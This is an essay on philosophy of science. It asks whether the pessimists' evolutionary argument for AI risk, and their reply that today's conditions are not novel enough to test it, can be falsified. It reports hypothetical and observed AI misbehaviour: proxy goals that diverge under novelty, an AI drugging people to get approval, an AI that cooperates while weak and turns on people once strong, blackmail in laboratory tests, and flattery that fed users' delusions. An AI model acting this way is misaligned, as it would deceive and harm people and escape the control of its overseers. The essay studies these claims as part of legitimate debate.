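# Does the environmental-novelty reply make evolutionary predictions of AI risk unfalsifiable?

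## The prediction, the novelty reply and the charge against it

Some researchers, usually called pessimists, expect advanced AI to turn against human interests by default if companies keep training it by current methods. Others, called optimists, think this is unlikely, or that developers can avoid it by finding and correcting faults in the ordinary way. One of the pessimists' main arguments rests on human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, but people took up contraception once they had the technology. Pessimists argue that trained AI systems will likewise pursue something other than what their developers trained them for once conditions are new enough. When optimists answer that existing systems mostly behave well, pessimists reply that present conditions are not yet new enough to test the prediction. Optimists object that if pessimists can always postpone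 the test, nobody can ever refute the prediction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the fullest popular statement of the pessimists' case, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the dangers of advanced AI for two decades, and Soares is its president. Two months later, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the sharpest version of the complaint about testing in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for the AI company Mechanize. They described the book's method as closer to theology than to science.

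### Natural selection, fitness and gradient descent

Natural selection operates in any population whose members differ, pass on some of their differences, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them. Over the generations, traits that go with more offspring become more common, without any planning. Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels as an example in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, one of the web pages that accompany the book. Food is scarce in winter, and among the ancestors of squirrels, those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived to mate in spring a little more often than the rest. Squirrels now hoard nuts compulsively, without knowing that hoarding leads to descendants and perhaps without knowing that it leads to food. The few studies on the question suggest that they fail to recover more than 70 percent of the nuts they hide, mostly because they seem to forget where they put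 them.

Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, an individual's success in passing on its genes, directly through offspring or indirectly through relatives who carry copies of them. A child carries half of a parent's genes and a niece carries, on average, a quarter of her aunt's, so by this measure two extra nieces are worth one extra child. Fitness is a measure of results, so an animal can have high fitness without wanting it or being able to understand the concept.

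Gradient descent is the method by which developers train neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. A network is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which together turn an input such as a question into an output such as a reply. The weights start out random, and the first outputs are useless. The training program measures how far an output falls short, expresses the error as a single number L, and works out for every weight w whether a slight increase would raise or lower L. Then it moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

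w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η sets the size of the step. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) puts the number of repetitions in the billions. Chatbot developers train a network in stages. It first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of human text, then to imitate sample answers, then to give answers that human raters prefer. Recent models go through a further stage, which reinforces long chains of reasoning when they end in a correct solution. In the later stages the program raises a reward instead of lowering an error, but it still nudges the weights toward whatever scored better.

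### From sugar to AI

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that natural selection and AI training are similar in two respects, not that they are identical. Both change the insides of a thing according to how well its behaviour scores, and neither lets anyone write in a motive directly. Any motive that produces the right behaviour will do, so the one that emerges is likely to be whichever was easiest to reach. That may be a proxy, something that merely correlates with the target under the conditions at the time.

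Taste is their standard example. Our ancestors had to eat long before their brains could grasp nutrition, and genes could far more easily attach pleasure to the taste of sugar than to a concept of health. For a very long time this made no difference, because sweet foods supplied calories, which helped our ancestors survive. Then people learned to make food to suit their tastes. They now eat sweets that damage their health, and they have invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste for sugar without the calories that made that taste spread. Contraception similarly lets people have sex without reproducing. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this comparison, the pessimist argues that the link between parental love and fitness has also weakened in industrial societies, as people gained more options for looking after those they love.

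Yudkowsky and Soares grant that plenty of people want a couple of children and that some want many. But they argue in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, another of the book's web pages, that if people wanted fitness itself, they would compete for places at sperm and egg banks as fiercely as they do for places at elite universities, and most people ignore the chance. The page also reports an online poll in which more than 1,500 people considered paying one dollar so that a million children born the following year would each carry one of their chromosomes. About 49 percent declined. At $10,000, a fraction of the cost of raising a child, only 30 percent said they would accept. Yudkowsky and Soares count the prize as equal to 21,739 children, a million divided by the 46 chromosomes of a human cell. The figure should be about twice that, which helps their point, because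 an ordinary child gets only 23 chromosomes from each parent. They warn against taking the poll seriously, since the respondents were largely Yudkowsky's followers on Twitter and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

The evolutionary prediction extends this pattern to machines. In the passage of the book that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares say there will be no simple, predictable relationship between what developers think they are asking for and what they get. The mismatch can arise in what the training actually teaches, in which motivations form inside the AI, and in how the AI acts on those motivations once it has more power. They say the preferences of a mature AI will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its makers trained it.

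Their example on the website is an AI trained to paint a barn red. It may have acquired a liking for red barns, or equally for smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner, and most probably it has some mixture of these. Any of these likings would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour in an AI that was much cleverer and had more options. In a grimmer version in the AI Frontiers summary, developers train an AI to make people express approval, and once the AI has more control over its surroundings than it had in training, it finds that drugging people works best.

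Yudkowsky and Soares describe the current politeness of chatbots as an equilibrium among many inner forces pushing in different directions. The balance depends on those forces, on how intelligent the AI is, and on what inputs it receives. They ask what would happen to it if the AI became smarter, gained more control over its own inputs, or found itself in a world that it had changed. Each of these is a much greater novelty than a question the AI has not met before. The optimists' evidence is mostly about unfamiliar questions and tasks, while the pessimists are thinking mostly about a change in what the AI can do.

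The prediction is therefore that the AI will behave roughly as its developers hoped while conditions resemble training, perhaps with minor oddities. Once conditions are different enough, its behaviour should diverge from what they intended, as human behaviour diverged from what promotes fitness.

### Good behaviour and the reply to it

Machine-learning researchers use the term out-of-distribution for situations unlike those a system met in training. In a mild sense, chatbots meet such situations constantly. Barnett and colleagues observe that millions of people use AI systems every day in a wide variety of situations that never appeared in the training data, and that developers often give these systems new powers, such as access to more tools. Yet people "rarely, if ever" catch them plotting to kill everyone, although Barnett and colleagues think the theory would most naturally predict such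 plotting. They also find the trend encouraging. OpenAI's language models became dramatically more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5, and this didn't result from any single discovery. The company released models, saw what went wrong and patched it.

The optimist can add that human evolution does not look much like that history. If small departures from training could expose a hidden mismatch, billions of conversations should have exposed a serious one by now.

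The pessimists reply that good behaviour today does not count against the prediction, because today's conditions are not new enough. This novelty reply has a plain form and an evolutionary one. In the plain form, Yudkowsky and Soares note that companies train AIs to act friendly and helpful, so it is no surprise when AIs act that way in circumstances similar to training. *Sharp left turn discourse* contains a blunter version. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which AI abilities leap ahead and the methods that kept earlier systems in line stop working. According to one passage, arguments about what will follow the turn are "as yet untested" because it has not happened, and nobody can settle them by observing today's models.

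Soares developed the evolutionary form of the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking, in the episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), after the host, Spencer Greenberg, pressed him on the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-5. He imagines an observer of early humans who is choosing between two theories. The first is that humans care about reproductive fitness and all their pursuits serve it. The second is that they care about other things, and will invent contraception once they have a technological civilisation. The observer sees humans eating well and raising children, and sees that the cleverer ones raise more. Both theories predict this, because in that environment the other things humans cared about led to children too. So the observer can't learn which theory is true, however long they watch. Soares applies the same reasoning to AI. One theory is that developers are learning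 to make AIs care about the right things. The other is that AIs care about strange things which overlap with the right ones during training. Both predict today's helpful chatbots, so "what we're seeing is not evidence either way".

Soares grants that an observer who knew what to look for might have noticed humans gorging on honeycomb and suspected a sweet tooth with no natural limit. The equivalent for AI is behaviour in odd or high-pressure situations, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this evidence already favours them. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, their longest answer to the optimists' observation, lists six kinds of misbehaviour, from blackmail in laboratory tests to flattery that fed users' delusions, as signs of "alien drives". They therefore count such exceptions as evidence, while treating ordinary good behaviour as almost no evidence at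 all.

The same answer gives two other reasons for discounting good behaviour, both separate from the novelty reply. First, if developers have repeatedly rewarded a chatbot for saying that it is friendly, its saying so is weak evidence of what goes on inside it, whether the environment is new or old. Second, a future superintelligence may have little in common with current models, either because AIs will have redesigned themselves or because a new method will have replaced today's, so lessons about current models may not transfer at all. A person could accept both reasons and still reject the novelty reply, for instance by holding that what a chatbot says about itself is worthless as evidence but that its conduct over a million unfamiliar tasks is a good test.

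The novelty reply leads to postponement. Suppose a developer gives a model new tools and it behaves well. A pessimist can say that the tools were not much of a change. If the developer then lets the model work unsupervised for a week and it behaves well again, the pessimist can say that a week at a company that can still switch it off is nothing like real power. Either answer may be correct. Early humans went without contraception for a very long time, and an observer who gave up on the second theory after the first hundred thousand years would have been wrong. But the reply as stated does not specify how much novelty is enough, so a pessimist can give the same answer after every later test.

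### The charge

Barnett had been making the complaint since at least 2024, when MIRI announced a communications strategy of saying bluntly what it believed about extinction. Barnett liked the bluntness but thought extinction much less likely. Several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80 percent if there was no global pause, while Barnett put it below 20 percent. Barnett also wrote that MIRI's researchers rarely offered novel predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe, which made their theories appear unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show them to be wrong. Barnett argued that anyone whose model of the world supported such sweeping claims so confidently should be able to derive some earlier predictions from it that others could check. Barnett's comment did not discuss evolution, but it attributed to MIRI the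 same prediction that the evolutionary argument makes, that an AI's long-term values would bear almost no relation to those its makers tried to instil, even after careful testing in diverse environments.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* expanded the comment into a full critique, this time of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory supported by evidence. They say it would be unreasonable to demand that Yudkowsky and Soares produce an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. But they call a theory of deep learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if it covers only future superintelligent systems and yields no testable prediction about earlier ones.

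The essay conflates four complaints under that heading, though any one of them could apply to a pessimist without the others.

The 2024 complaint is that the theory predicts what a superintelligence will do but predicts little or nothing about the systems that come before it. According to the theory itself, by the time anyone could check the prediction, it would be too late for the result to be useful.

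Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about AI long before language models existed. According to Barnett and colleagues, they neither foresaw such models nor predicted that systems that use language and reason as well as today's do would be easy to make friendly. When such systems arrived, the two argued that their theories had been compatible with them all along. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether the two have been reinterpreting their old claims or whether the claims were always vague enough to fit anything, and say the result is the same either way.

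**One-sided counting of evidence.** When a chatbot is kind, Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". When chatbots misbehave, they say the cases look just like what their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues think the misbehaviour looks human, not alien, and that the grounds for dismissing the kindness could be used to dismiss anything. They give the example of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be a plot to poison everyone, and one could even say that most possible goals involving shared cookies are not generous, but nobody takes the idea of a plot seriously without some specific sign of one.

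Barnett and colleagues write that Yudkowsky and Soares "rarely define their concepts precisely" and explain them through parables whose meaning is ambiguous. They make this complaint about the book in general, but it applies especially to the novelty reply, which depends on conditions being "far out-of-distribution", a common phrase in this debate, or at least new enough. If nobody has said what to measure, or how far counts as far, two people can watch the same model do the same unfamiliar task and disagree about whether it tested the prediction.

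Barnett and colleagues also dispute the book's claim that engineers must get alignment right before crossing a sharp line, which they can do only once. That claim is about when the test comes, whereas the four complaints are about whether there is any test that people could learn from.

### Whether evolution is the right comparison

Many critics object to a much earlier step in the argument, the comparison with evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, and later Barnett and colleagues hold that gradient descent is more like the learning a person does in a lifetime than like natural selection, which can alter only the genome and not what a brain has learned. Someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, and in that sense you do get what you train for. Pope adds that ancestral and modern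 humans are separate training runs rather than one trained system in two environments, because each generation's brains learn afresh in the world they are born into.

The pessimists Yudkowsky and Soares describe this difference themselves in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, but draw the opposite conclusion from it. Evolution had to fit everything into a genome of about 750 megabytes, they write, while gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters directly. They argue that with so little room, genes for being a real friend were a compact way to make a creature that looked like a good friend, whereas gradient descent has enough room to produce the appearance without the friendship. People who worry about AI also disagree about how much lifetime learning matters in humans. Steven Byrnes, answering a question that CuriousApe11 (2023) posed in *Natural Selection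 vs Gradient Descent*, held that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm that then runs within a lifetime, and placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to a rival school that gives such learning less weight.

If Pope is right, the evolutionary prediction loses much of its support, and the story of the observer among early humans no longer works as a precedent. The question of testability remains, because the same prediction can be made without appealing to evolution. The barn painter example makes the argument without biology. Many different motives fit the same training record, so the record cannot show which of them the AI has. A pessimist who never mentioned evolution again could still expect trained values to diverge from intended ones under enough novelty, and could still answer each good result by saying that there had not been enough. The pessimist would still need to explain to the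 optimist what would count as enough. Even a perfect analogy with evolution would not provide that explanation. In human history the divergence came after people had contraception, but we cannot tell from this how close a given AI system is to the equivalent point.

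## When a theory may be rescued by an added assumption

When a prediction has failed, scientists have often kept the theory and added an assumption to explain the failure. Some of the best theories in physics would not have survived otherwise. So optimists have to show that pessimists explained an awkward result badly, not just that they explained it away. Philosophers of science have argued for about a century over what makes such a rescue good or bad.

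### The dispute as an inference

The optimists' argument against the evolutionary prediction runs like this:

1. If trained values come apart from intended ones under enough novelty, and present conditions are novel enough, then AI systems will visibly diverge from what their developers intended.
2. AI systems do not visibly diverge in any serious way.
3. So either trained values do not come apart under enough novelty, or present conditions are not novel enough.

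The inference is valid. Pessimists sometimes dispute line 2 by pointing to misbehaviour, but those who give the novelty reply accept it for the sake of argument and take the second option in line 3. The pessimists' core claim, which they mean to keep, is that trained values diverge from the intended ones under enough novelty. Deriving an observable prediction from this claim requires an auxiliary hypothesis, the further assumption that present conditions are novel enough. Logic permits both the optimists' response, which is to drop the core claim, and the pessimists', which is to drop the auxiliary hypothesis.

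Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, argued early in the twentieth century that every test in physics leaves this kind of choice open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes one of his examples. Physicists who thought light was a stream of particles had predicted that it would travel faster in water than in air, while the rival wave theory implied the opposite. Léon Foucault compared the speeds and found that light was faster in air. Many people thought this disproved the particle theory, but Duhem argued that it showed only that at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction was false. Those included assumptions Newton's followers had made about how water acts on the particles, and a physicist could have changed these and kept the particle theory.

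The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point in 1951 from physics to all knowledge. If you believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street and you see none, you can give up the belief, or decide that you are on a different street or hallucinating. You could keep the belief whatever you saw, if you changed enough of your other beliefs. Quine did not think that all these responses were equally sensible. He thought that people usually make the smallest change that will do, and that they prefer beliefs that are simple and explain a lot. Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, later complained that many writers infer that evidence cannot settle much from the fact that logic lets you keep any belief. A pessimist who cites Duhem has therefore shown only that the novelty reply is not a fallacy.

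It also matters who made the assumption that failed. Newton's followers had themselves asserted the assumptions they needed to derive the speed of light in water. In the AI dispute, the optimist is usually the one who says that present conditions are novel enough. The evolutionary prediction applied from the start only if conditions were novel enough, so a pessimist who never said that chatbots would meet that condition has nothing to withdraw. On this reading, the novelty reply is not a rescue, because no prediction failed. But a pessimist who has never said what would meet the condition has not yet ruled out any possible observation.

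### Popper's rule

Karl Popper, who made falsifiability famous as the mark of science, knew that people can save any theory from any result. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, he listed ways of doing it. They can add an assumption, change what the terms mean, accuse the experimenter of error or lying, or say that a cleverer theorist will solve the problem one day. He concluded that to tell whether a theory is empirical, you have to look at how its supporters treat it rather than at its logical form, so he proposed rules for their conduct.

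Popper accepted an added assumption only if it made the theory more testable, meaning that the theory rules out more possible observations with the assumption than without it. He made an exception for harmless assumptions about particular events, such as that a measurement nobody can repeat was a mistake.

Suppose a pessimist predicted that an AI agent would show its true aims if it worked unsupervised for a week, and the agent behaved well all week. The pessimist could reply that a week was not enough. That makes the theory less testable, because it used to rule out a week of good behaviour and now rules out nothing. The pessimist could instead reply that the agent behaved well because the company could still switch it off, and that it will misbehave once it can copy itself to computers the company doesn't control. This second reply rules out good behaviour in a situation the original prediction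 did not mention, so Popper's rule allows it.

An assumption can look untestable just because nobody has worked out what follows from it, so the rule can be wrongly used against an opponent. This happened with Popper's own example of a bad assumption. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz explained this by supposing that objects shrink slightly in the direction they move. Popper wrote that this idea had no testable consequences. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1959 that it did, and Popper admitted the mistake, though he still thought the idea less testable than Einstein's theory of relativity.

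Popper also had a rule about words. Scientists may redefine a term if it helps, but they must then treat the result as a new theory and examine it afresh, and they may not change their usage on the quiet. This bears directly on phrases such as "far out-of-distribution". Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked in London and started from Popper's ideas, gave a good illustration from geometry of how such changes can empty a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) retells it. Take a solid with flat faces, such as a cube, and count its corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F). Mathematicians conjectured that for all such solids

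V − E + F = 2

For a cube, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces (V − E + F) is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a square picture frame with bevelled faces, it is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A defender of the conjecture that V − E + F = 2 for all solids can reply that a picture frame isn't a proper solid because it has a hole, and can exclude the next counterexample in the same way. If every counterexample is excluded like this, the conjecture becomes the trivially true claim that V − E + F = 2 for all solids for which V − E + F = 2.

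The evolutionary prediction would also become unfalsifiable if "novel enough" meant "novel enough to make trained values diverge". Pessimists do not define it that way, but someone who decides whether a test was novel enough only after seeing whether the AI misbehaved is using that definition in practice.

### Judging a series of theories

Popper's rule deals with one added assumption at a time. *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1970) uses an imaginary case to show why this may not be enough. A physicist working before Einstein uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet, but the planet strays from it. The physicist proposes that a second planet, too small for existing telescopes to detect, is pulling on the first, and asks for a bigger telescope. The new telescope shows nothing, so the physicist proposes that a cloud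 of cosmic dust is hiding the second planet and asks for a satellite to look for the cloud. The satellite finds no cloud, so the physicist proposes that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Another satellite finds no field. Either someone then proposes yet another assumption, or people stop discussing the case.

Lakatos told the story to show that even Newton's theory, taken alone, does not rule out any observation. A pessimist can keep postponing the test of the evolutionary prediction in a similar way, though the physicist does better by saying each time what to build and what it should find. Each assumption in the story satisfies Popper's rule, and something seems wrong only when one looks at the whole series.

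Lakatos therefore proposed to judge series of theories. He called a series a research programme if its theories share a core claim (the "hard core") and differ in their auxiliary hypotheses (the "protective belt"). When a prediction fails, the programme's supporters change the belt and leave the core alone. Lakatos thought they were often right to do so, but he judged the resulting series by its new predictions. In the version of his essay printed in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, he calls a series theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some fact that nobody expected, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions also come true. A series that fails on either count is degenerating. One can tell at once by analysis whether a new version predicts more than the old one, but he admitted that finding out whether its extra predictions are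 true may take "an indefinite time".

A prediction supports a theory only if it was improbable given what people already knew. Lakatos remarked that someone who has seen one white swan makes no progress by predicting another. Optimists about AI risk face the same difficulty when they predict that the next chatbot will be polite like the earlier ones.

Lakatos's favourite examples were Newton's programme, which he considered a success, and Marxism, which he considered a failure. Edmond Halley used Newton's laws to calculate a comet's orbit and predict its return, and the comet came back in 1758, after Halley's death. Marxists, according to Lakatos, had predicted that workers would grow poorer, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrial country, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest. When these predictions failed, Marxists explained each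 failure with assumptions "cooked up after the event".

A research programme can recover from a bad period. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the programme that explained group differences in intelligence test scores by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence of large differences in scores between generations of the same populations. Heredity could not explain these differences, so the environmental programme moved ahead.

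Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, objected that if scientists must abandon degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered, but if they may continue, it is hard to see what Lakatos's standard forbids. Lakatos answered that he was offering a way to appraise programmes, not telling anyone what to work on. People may stick with a degenerating programme as long as they openly admit how badly it is doing. By that standard, a pessimist may keep the core claim through a long run of good behaviour by AI, but must say plainly that this is not the record of a successful programme, unless the theory predicted the good behaviour.

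### What makes a fact new

Lakatos's first definition of a new fact had the embarrassing consequence that Einstein's general theory of relativity gained no support from explaining a slight shift in Mercury's orbit. Newton's laws do not explain this shift. Einstein's theory explained it in 1915, and most physicists regard this as one of the theory's triumphs. But astronomers had known about the shift for decades, so it was not a new fact by Lakatos's definition.

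Elie Zahar proposed a repair in 1973, under which a known fact can count as new for a theory if the theorist did not design the theory to explain it. Einstein, for example, was working on other problems, but his equations also gave the correct figure for the shift in Mercury's orbit. John Worrall developed the idea in 1978 and 1985, arguing that evidence counts as new for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory.

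The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that shows why it is appealing to give a theory more credit for predicting results than for being fitted to them afterward. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results before the first toss, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both now make the same claim about the same 100 tosses, but almost everyone would trust the second person's final prediction more, because that person seems to have some method for predicting the coin.

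Critics such as Jarrett Leplin objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions are irrelevant to whether the theory is good. Worrall's mature version avoids part of this objection because it depends on whether anyone needed the evidence to arrive at the theory, regardless of what the theorist knew. Colin Howson showed that evidence can support a theory even when someone built the theory from it. Suppose you draw many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and estimate the share of black tickets from your results. Your estimate is well supported even though you fitted it to the data, because you already know how such draws behave.

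Contraception is evidence of this kind for the evolutionary prediction. People knew about it before anyone used it to build a theory of trained minds, so the theory gets no credit for predicting it. It can still support the theory, as the tickets support the estimate, but only if we already have good reason to think that gradient descent resembles natural selection in the relevant way, which Pope denies.

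### Three effects that failed to appear

Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun in 1543. If he was right, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones as the Earth moves from one side of its orbit to the other. Astronomers call this shift parallax, and nobody could see it. Copernicus's explanation was that the stars are too far away. If d is a star's distance, in multiples of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, then its parallax in seconds of arc (a second is 1/3600 of a degree) is

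p = 206,265 / d

So when astronomers failed to see a shift of a given size, they could calculate how far away the star had to be. Tycho Brahe, the best observer of the sixteenth century, thought the required distances were absurd.

Estimates of the stars' distances kept growing. James Bradley looked for parallax in the 1720s and found none. He judged that he would have noticed a shift of one arcsecond, which put his stars more than 200,000 times as far away as the Sun. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured a parallax of about a third of an arcsecond for the star 61 Cygni, which put it more than 600,000 times as far away as the Sun.

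For almost three centuries, each time astronomers failed to detect stellar parallax, the Copernicans said it must be smaller, which is the kind of reply optimists accuse pessimists of making. But the Copernicans had other reasons to believe that the Earth moves and that the stars are distant. In the seventeenth century Christiaan Huygens compared the brightness of Sirius with that of the Sun and estimated that Sirius was nearly 28,000 times as far away. His figure was much too low, but it did not depend on the missing parallax. Bradley, while searching for parallax, found a different yearly shift in the stars, which comes from the Earth's motion combined with the finite speed of light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Lakatos notes that astronomers had long regarded the Sun-centred view as established by the time anyone measured a parallax.

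Urbain Le Verrier twice proposed unseen matter to explain why a planet strayed from its calculated path. The first planet was Uranus. In the 1840s Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each supposed that an unknown planet was disturbing it, and calculated that planet's position. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin looked where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune the same night, within one degree of the predicted place. In 1859 Le Verrier reported the trouble with Mercury's orbit and again proposed unseen matter, this time close to the Sun. Astronomers looked for the supposed planet, named Vulcan, for decades, especially during eclipses. Several thought they had seen it, but no sighting held up. Some then suggested a swarm of small bodies or a cloud of dust instead, but Einstein's theory explained Mercury's orbit without any of these.

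Inspecting the reasoning could not have shown anyone that Neptune existed and Vulcan did not. Both proposals satisfied Popper's rule, which selects assumptions for being testable, not for being true. If Le Verrier had said only that something was disturbing Uranus, he would have been right, but nobody would have found Neptune that way.

Supersymmetry is a more recent and less successful case. According to this theory, every known kind of particle has a partner, and since nobody has seen any partners, they must be heavier than the particles we know. The theory does not determine their masses. But from the early 1980s many physicists expected the next colliders to find them, because fairly light partners would explain why the Higgs boson is not enormously heavy. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, closed one collider in 2000 without finding any. Its successor, the Large Hadron Collider,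 found the Higgs boson in 2012 but no partners. By 2018 its experiments had ruled out one important kind, the gluino, up to about 2,000 times the mass of a proton in the simplest versions of the theory, compared with a few hundred times before the collider started. As the limits rose, many theorists raised the masses they expected.

Each increase in the expected mass was legitimate, since the theory permits heavy partners. But the reason for expecting partners within experimental reach was an argument that they should be light, and that argument weakens with each increase. The Copernicans gained support from other evidence while they waited for parallax, whereas the defenders of supersymmetry have been losing their reason to expect partners at the masses they can search. The claim that partners exist at some mass is unaffected, but the claim that they are light enough to explain the Higgs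 boson's mass is in serious doubt.

### The novelty reply by these standards

The novelty reply predates ChatGPT, so it could not have been designed to explain away ChatGPT's good behavior. In a 2008 book chapter, ten years before OpenAI's first GPT model, Yudkowsky discussed an AI that its makers train to produce human smiles. While it is weak, it makes people smile, but once it is powerful enough, it fills space with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky warned that this kind of failure is dangerous because the system seems to work in one context and then fails when the context changes. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that cooperates while it is weak and turns on people when it is strong.

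Zahar distinguished three ways in which an added assumption can be ad hoc. It may have no new testable consequences, it may have new consequences but none that have been confirmed yet, or it may not fit the guiding ideas of the research programme. The novelty reply is not ad hoc in the third way, because it fits the pessimists' guiding ideas very well. They argue that AI systems learn proxies that match the target in training but differ from it elsewhere, so they should expect good behaviour in conditions close to training.

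The environmental-novelty reply has trouble with testable consequences. The general statement that AI will behave well until conditions are new enough is old, but the judgement that a particular test was not new enough is often made after the test, and the age of the general statement does not support that judgement. If pessimists had said in 2014 that an AI could hold billions of conversations, write most of a company's software and work alone for days without facing conditions that were new enough, today's good behaviour would not be a problem for them. Finding out whether they said anything like this requires checking their past predictions.

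Pessimists have grounds for the reply that don't depend on the good behaviour they are explaining. An AI that cannot take control of anything important cannot show what it would do if it could. And as the barn painter example shows, many different motives fit the same good conduct. These grounds suggest that ordinary conversations are a poor test, much as the faintness of Sirius suggested that parallax would be hard to see. But they don't justify putting the line in any particular place, because a pessimist can appeal to them with equal force after a model has run a whole company for a year.

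Pessimists also say roughly where the effect will appear: in the decisive regime, where an AI could take control if it tried. That is some help, but they have no counterpart to the parallax formula, which astronomers could use to calculate the shift expected at any distance. The Copernicans held that the shift was there all along and that better instruments would reveal it. If the gap between trained and intended values works like that, some careful measurement of today's models should already show a small gap, and it should grow as conditions become stranger. If the gap stays invisible until an AI gains some crucial ability, as people's indifference to fitness was hard to see before contraception, better instruments may not help. The first possibility is much easier to test, but pessimists have drawn on both. They cite the early human's taste for honeycomb as a faint sign of what was coming,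 and they also say that studying today's models cannot settle what happens after the sharp left turn.

The history of parallax shows that a theory can be right even when its defenders have to keep revising its predictions. But repeated revision is a good reason to ask what else supports the theory, and whether that support has been growing or, as with supersymmetry, shrinking. A pessimist who raises the predicted threshold for danger after each new model needs an argument for the new threshold that would have been just as good before the model came out.

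### Untestable and false

Barnett and colleagues treat unfalsifiability as a sign that something is not science. That test comes from Popper, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* reports that most people working on the question agree it does not work. Laudan argued in 1983 that no criterion would work because science is too varied. Others have since revived the search for one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* notes.

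In 1982 Judge William Overton struck down an Arkansas law that required schools to teach creation science alongside evolution, partly on the ground that creation science was not falsifiable. The Panda's Thumb's *Laudan, demarcation and the vacuity of Intelligent design* (2006) recounts that Laudan disagreed, holding that creation science is testable and falsifiable. Creationists say, for instance, that the Earth is only some thousands of years old. Laudan objected that such claims had failed their tests, and that calling them unfalsifiable was too lenient.

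Optimists say that nothing could refute the pessimists' theory, but also that the good behaviour of today's models is evidence against it. Both complaints can be true only if they apply to different versions of the theory. Lakatos made a similar point about Popper, who had called Marxism both irrefutable and refuted. Lakatos said that the core of Marxism was irrefutable by itself, and that history had refuted the core combined with particular assumptions. In the same way, the claim that trained values stop producing good behaviour under the novelty that chatbots meet every day looks false, but no present result could refute the weaker claim that they do so under enough novelty.

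A claim that nobody can test yet is also different from one that nobody could ever test. If "novel enough" means whatever makes values diverge, the core claim is empty, and no observation could ever count against it. If it means that an AI could take control of a country's power grid and armed forces without anyone being able to stop it, the claim is definite, but nobody can safely test it. According to Symmetry's *Falsifiability and physics*, Popper was worried less about physics than about theories vague enough to fit any evidence, such as Freud's. String theory has a different problem, which is that it describes lengths far too small for any foreseeable experiment.

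A claim that nobody can test may still be true. In about 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried all distant galaxies out of sight. Astronomers living then will see only one large galaxy, and if one of them suggests that billions of others exist, they will be right, but nobody will be able to check.

People can also be too quick to decide that a test is impossible. Suppose a community has always lived in an underground bunker. They know that things fall, and one of them proposes that all objects attract one another. They could test this by hanging up two heavy lead balls and measuring the faint pull between them, as Henry Cavendish did in 1798. But if nobody thought of that experiment, they might decide the proposal was untestable, because objects in the bunker don't seem to attract one another and they cannot look at the planets.

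Unfalsifiability might still count a little against claims that have no deadline. It can't count against an empty claim, because if no observation bears on a claim, none bears on its denial, and the same fact can't be evidence against both. But a claim without a deadline can be unfalsifiable while its denial is falsifiable. No amount of good behaviour can refute the claim that trained values will fail at some level of novelty, while one clear failure would refute the claim that they never will. An optimist who makes the second claim takes a risk that the pessimist doesn't, and Popper would have given credit for that, but it doesn't make the optimist right. In 1800, for example, the claim that no star has a measurable parallax was false, even though it was bolder than the claim that some star does, because a single good measurement could have refuted the first and no search, however long,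 could have refuted the second.

Great confidence in a claim that nobody can yet check should make people suspicious. No AI system has yet been in the decisive regime, so the high estimates of extinction risk that Barnett attributed to people at MIRI have to rest on arguments about evolution, about how many motives fit the same behaviour, and about what very capable systems would do. Arguments can sometimes justify that much confidence. Physicists are sure how gravity works in places that nobody will ever visit because they have tested the law of gravity in many places that people can reach. Pessimists who discount nearly all the good behaviour that can be observed now have to find other support for their claim.

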